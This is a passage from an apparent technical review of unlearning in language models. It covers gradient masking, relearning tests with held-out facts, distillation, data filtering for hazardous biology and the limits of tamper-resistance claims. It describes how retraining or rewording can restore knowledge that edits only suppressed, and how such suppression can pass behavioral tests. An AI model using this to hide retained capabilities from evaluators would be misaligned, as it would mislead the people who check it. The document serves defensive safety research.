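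### Choosing the location before training

All these methods have to find information that training has already stored. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues propose choosing the location in advance. During training, they multiply the gradients from each example by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, so that examples on a chosen topic can update only a chosen part of the network. After training, a developer deletes that part. Memorization Sinks applies a similar idea to individual passages.

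Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. In each layer block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training treated three groups of articles differently:

- Articles labeled as biology ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights.
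- A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- All remaining articles updated the whole network as usual, because some might contain unlabeled biology.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

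| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model with masking therefore needed seven times as many steps as the one with RMU, and about as many as models that had seen little biology. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a low test score. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse in general, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on other topics. Later in retraining, its recovery matched that of the model with the weak filter.

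They also tested the effect of missing labels, using a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model after deletion was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Unlabeled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights even without a mask, probably because these weights already handled Spanish, so the gradients were largest there.

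Knowing a language includes both grammar rules and stored words, so the method can be used without determining whether the unwanted knowledge is a lookup or a general mechanism. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence about which of the two the deleted units contained.

The method has several limitations. A developer must decide what to remove before training and label at least some of it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model did only as well on general topics as an ordinarily trained model would have with 5–6% less computation. The models were also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Like a model trained on filtered data, the edited model could probably still use hazardous information in the prompt.

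To avoid training a new model from scratch, the later *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Further training on hazardous text updates only the router and a removable group of experts. Tokens from general text can't be routed to that group, so training on them updates only the router and the other experts. The hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should then decay, because training no longer reinforces it there. But attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen, so this training can't erase any hazardous knowledge stored in them.

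*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) places new behavior in removable adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model. It uses models with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning on examples, while earlier work on gradient routing used at most 5 billion. Deleting an adapter can remove what the model learned during this training, but anything it learned earlier remains in the frozen weights.

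## How to test whether a fact or a skill was removed

A developer who zeroes a few units and sees a behavior stop may want to announce that the model has lost the capability. Written out in full, the argument for that claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. With the units off, the model fails on the inputs the researcher tried.
2. Those units were the only part of the model that could produce the behavior.
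3. The failed inputs represent the whole capability.
4. Nothing left in the model can restore the behavior cheaply.
5. Therefore the capability is gone.

The ablation establishes only the first premise. If the units are a lookup, the third premise is usually false. In the invented example, ablating 15 neurons that store only the 20 failed sums would leave the other 142 sums with the same final digits unaffected. If the claim concerns a single fact, such as a phone number, the third premise is instead about different wordings of the question.

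The fourth premise is the weak one if the units were one part of a shared mechanism. Zeroing the 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums and dates doesn't alter the attention heads that fetch the numbers or the later layers that turn a total into a month, so retraining would have to rebuild only the missing step.

The second premise can fail in either case, because a model may have several routes to one answer, as the edited image generators did.

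The conclusion also depends on what "the capability" means. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes a broader concept or behavior. Deleting 20 stored sums could succeed as untraining but would fail as unlearning if the model could still do addition in general.

How hard it should be to recover removed information depends on why it was removed. Shankar and colleagues consider it enough for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions, but for hazardous knowledge they require the model to be equivalent to one that never had it.

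### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training data would differ, and so would the trained weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterward would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

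$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights, *U(θ)* the weights after unlearning, and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a set *T* and a set *V*.
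4. Retrain the model on *T*.
5. Test it on *V*.

Retraining on *T* can't teach the facts in *V*, because the two sets are unrelated. But the unlearning method suppressed both, so undoing the suppression for one may undo it for the other. If the model then answers questions about *V* well above chance, the information must still have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They applied these methods to facts written as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with four-option questions. Their main results include only edits after which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

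Three datasets covered facts from the model's original training: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and a reduced version of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To make the WMDP questions independent, the researchers cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. They measured

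$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

and found rates above 88% for every method on all three datasets. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the event years.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the 25% a model would score by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which restores about 83% of the original advantage over guessing. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

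Two methods had the opposite result on the fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years. The researchers first had to teach the model these pairs by fine-tuning. The recovery rate remained high after RMU, but after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers it was below 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the pairs. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above 25%, as one would expect from picking the best of many runs on only 157 questions.

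An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and the researchers could recover the information with that version. After they corrected the error, they mostly couldn't. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that unlearning tests based on newly taught facts may overestimate how well a method works.

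Retraining on some birthdays can revive others that are still present in the model, even though random birthdays have little in common. In another experiment, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. The birthdays had to still be present, because the layers that learned them had not changed. Accuracy after unlearning was 35%, and retraining on some birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. The low recovery in the main experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that two of the methods removed most of the birthdays.

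If retraining on some of the facts brings back the others, those others were still in the weights, but a lack of recovery doesn't show that they are gone. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. A researcher also has to make sure that the facts are independent, unlike the basketball players' sports in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

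### Why untaught facts return

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined a network small enough for researchers to read its contents directly from the weights. After they erased one logical rule and trained the network on unrelated rules, the erased rule often became identifiable again. During this retraining, the weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure, so random drift reversing a small edit doesn't explain the recovery well. This is direct evidence, though only from a toy network, that what remains in a model after an edit can restore what the edit removed.

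In language models, the form of the retraining text seems to matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on text about the same topic restored none of the forgotten keywords, while retraining on sentences with a similar structure restored them within a few updates. A researcher who retrains only on text about the same topic could therefore miss facts that are still in the model.

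*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) gives some evidence of a better method, JensUn++. Knowledge forgotten with it reportedly did not resurface when the model trained further on material it was meant to keep. That is a milder test than retraining on part of the forgotten material, which targets the suppression directly.

Changing the wording of the questions can also expose surviving facts, without any retraining. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to models from five families and then applied various unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. Some unlearned models closely resembled their matching model on the wordings used in training. But on new wordings, their average loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which makes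 the answers about 17 times as probable.

Rewording the questions doesn't always reveal that a fact is still in the model. Yang and Yeung built models that kept all the facts but subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of the answers they were supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, such a model passed every test that involved only running it. They point out that retraining would expose the suppression, because the model relearns the answers instantly.

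### Skills and models that never had them

No one can split a skill into unrelated halves. A model trained on half of a set of programming problems will get better at the other half, so correct answers on that other half could come from new learning rather than from a skill that was never removed. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover skills.

Recovery after relearning can be misleading, because a network may recover a class it had never learned. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers trained from scratch without one class of images. They scored 0% on that class at first, but after one relearning method they recognized between 39% and 86% of its test images, depending on the class. Ordinary networks scored between 74% and 98%. The networks trained without the class had no knowledge specific to it for relearning to uncover, but their general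 visual features made it easy to learn.

A relearning test for a skill needs a control model that is comparable to the edited one but never saw the data in question. The researcher retrains both models in the same way and compares how fast they improve.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models for hazardous biology. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two entries from their list of suspicious terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker filter used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents in the final phase. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

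The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed topics, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it better than all the alternatives tested, but still learned some of the material.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a second comparison that is easier to interpret. They trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which can't teach much hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does, quickly regained the knowledge. Recovery from unrelated text, like recovery of untaught facts, is good evidence of suppression because the retraining data didn't contain the answers.

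Filtered models are an imperfect control. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, so the models may also lack harmless background knowledge that would speed up relearning. If an edited model relearns faster than they do, the reason may be that it kept general biology knowledge, not the hazardous facts. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information in the prompt, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to use them.

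Filtering training data also seems to work better for some targets than for others. Removing toxic text has not consistently made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering should work better on stored facts than on a general mechanism that a model can learn from many kinds of text.

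Their work also shows why a control can be useful for facts. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could learn this shortcut from retraining on some questions and apply it to the rest without any knowledge of biology. If the original model scores 80%, as in the earlier illustration, the shortcut alone would produce a recovery rate of about 58%. That is too low to explain a rate of 88%, but the shortcut still makes the WMDP questions weaker evidence than the event years.

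Some facts are easy to guess even without such a shortcut. Yang and Yeung found that a model trained without part of TOFU had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the missing answers, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions. An unlearned model that gives those answers some probability hasn't necessarily retained anything.

### Copying the behavior of a model that never learned

Comparison with a control can also show whether matching the control's behavior is enough to establish removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English and Korean, and other models to do all four arithmetic operations. The skills to remove were Korean in the first case and multiplication and division in the second. For each case, they trained a control without the unwanted skill, then trained two students to imitate the control's output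 probabilities. One student started from the weights of the model that had the skill, and the other from random weights.

Before retraining, both students behaved almost exactly like the control. All three models then received up to 500 steps of training on the unwanted skill, at several learning rates. The student that had started with the skill relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the control. Since the two students had behaved alike, the difference must come from what remained in the first one's weights. Those remains could be stored Korean words, parts of a multiplication mechanism, or both.

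This suggests that a practical way to remove a skill is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new network copies the old one's behavior but none of its weights. In some of the experiments, networks made this way relearned the skill almost as slowly as the control. The results were worse when the unlearning method had worked poorly. After RMU, for example, the arithmetic model still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the wanted ones.

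Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the weights to

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where *θ* are the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α* determines how much of the old network is lost. They scored resistance to relearning on a scale defined by the control:

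$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each *P* is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after retraining. If the model that was only unlearned recovered to 80%, the control reached 30% and the UNDO model reached 35%, robustness would be (35 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.9. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the control with 60–80% of the computation used to train the control.

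The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning there but lowered general test scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general performance. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

Comparing an edited model with only one control can mislead, because controls trained in the same way also differ from each other. When Yang and Yeung repeated the training of their matching models, the typical upper range of the difference in loss on a single fact was 0.93, and in one model family it was 2.92. A gap between an edited model and its control means little unless it is larger than the gap between two controls.

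### Relearning speed depends on more than knowledge

Even a clear difference in relearning speed may not reflect a difference in knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a single weight *a*. It receives an input *x* of either 1 or −1 and outputs *ax*, and the right answer is *x*. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. But the loss is ½(*a* − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right.

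They also retested the models of O'Brien and colleagues. In many networks, one can rescale certain weights without changing any output, but this changes how far each training step moves the model. After one such rescaling, the filtered model learned the hazardous material about as fast as the unfiltered one had. After another, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, although it still knew everything it had known.

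These attacks lasted only 293 steps and used a basic form of gradient descent, so they don't overturn the 10,000-step results. But they show that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, and that a comparison with a control should include several training methods and learning rates. The held-out-facts test is less vulnerable to this problem. Rescaling might delay the return of hidden facts and produce a false pass, but it can't make a model correctly answer unguessable questions about facts it never learned.

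### Both tests on the 15 neurons

Suppose the model in the invented example gets all 100 trained sums and all 62 held-out sums wrong once the 15 neurons are off. The researcher retrains it on 50 of the trained sums, then tests it on the other 50 and the 62 held-out ones.

| Result after retraining | Other 50 trained sums | 62 held-out sums |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers were still in the model | right | wrong |
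| Retraining restored a rule or taught one | right | right |
| No recovery | wrong | wrong |

Correct answers to the other 50 trained sums don't prove on their own that the model still had those answers stored, because it could have just learned a rule for addition. A newly learned rule should also help with the held-out sums, so recovery limited to the trained sums points to stored answers. Training on deliberately wrong answers would give a cleaner test. If the training data included 36 + 49 = 12, the model couldn't work out that answer from other sums, so if it gave that answer again, it must still have had it stored.

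If both groups recover, the researcher needs a control model trained on the same data with all 162 sums removed, including any written in words or in price tables. The researcher then trains the edited model and the control on the same 50 sums. If the edited model needs 20 steps to get most of the other sums right and the control needs 200, part of the old mechanism probably survived. If both need 200, the test provides no evidence that it did.

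Both models might instead need only 20, because the control can already add every other pair of digits and may have to learn very little to handle 6 and 9. We would then learn almost nothing from the comparison about what remained after the edit. The result would still show that the edit offers little protection, because even a model that had never seen such sums could learn them almost at once.

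### What 50 failures in a row can establish

All of these tests use a limited number of questions. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of the inputs of some kind, the chance that it fails on *n* independently chosen ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model never gives the secret in 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would do so is about 5.8%. A model that still gives the secret in one out of 20 conversations could therefore pass. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials in a row without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

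The trials also have to be independent. Yang and Yeung report a case with no bad outcomes in 45 trials, which allows a true rate of up to 6.4%. But the 45 trials came from only nine model designs, and if trials with the same design tend to turn out alike, the limit is 28.3%. If the model treats a + b and b + a alike, the 62 held-out sums count as only 31 trials, and the limit rises from 4.7% to 9.2%.

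The formula assumes that the model can't succeed by guessing. With four options per question, a model without any knowledge should get about 12 or 13 out of 50 questions right. Getting none right would be strong evidence that the model can recognize the right answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce that result less than once in a million tests.

The limit applies only to the kind of input tested, however many trials are run. A model that fails on 50 sums written in symbols may still solve sums written in words, and one that fails on 50 ordinary questions may still give the answer to someone who is trying to extract it.

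### Reading the results

In the table, the edited model passes a test if the behavior stays absent. It passes the comparison with the control if it has no more knowledge than the control and relearns no faster.

| Test | Lookup: pass | Lookup: fail | Mechanism: pass | Mechanism: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs | Uninformative, since a lookup never covered them | Other units can work out the answers | The loss extends beyond the original test | The edit removed only part of the skill |
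| Other phrasings | These wordings don't reach the answer | The answer is still stored, unless it is guessable | The loss isn't limited to one format | Some way of calculating the answer remains |
| Other tasks | These tasks don't reach the answer | Another task can still reach the answer | The edit also affects these uses of the skill | The calculation still works elsewhere |
| Relearning | No sign of stored answers, but separately hidden ones may remain | Untaught, unguessable answers were still stored | The skill is slow to return under this training | Unclear without a control |
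| Never-trained control | Consistent with removal | Some stored information probably remains | Consistent with removal, but altered learning speed could hide a remnant | Part of the mechanism probably remains, if learning speeds are comparable |
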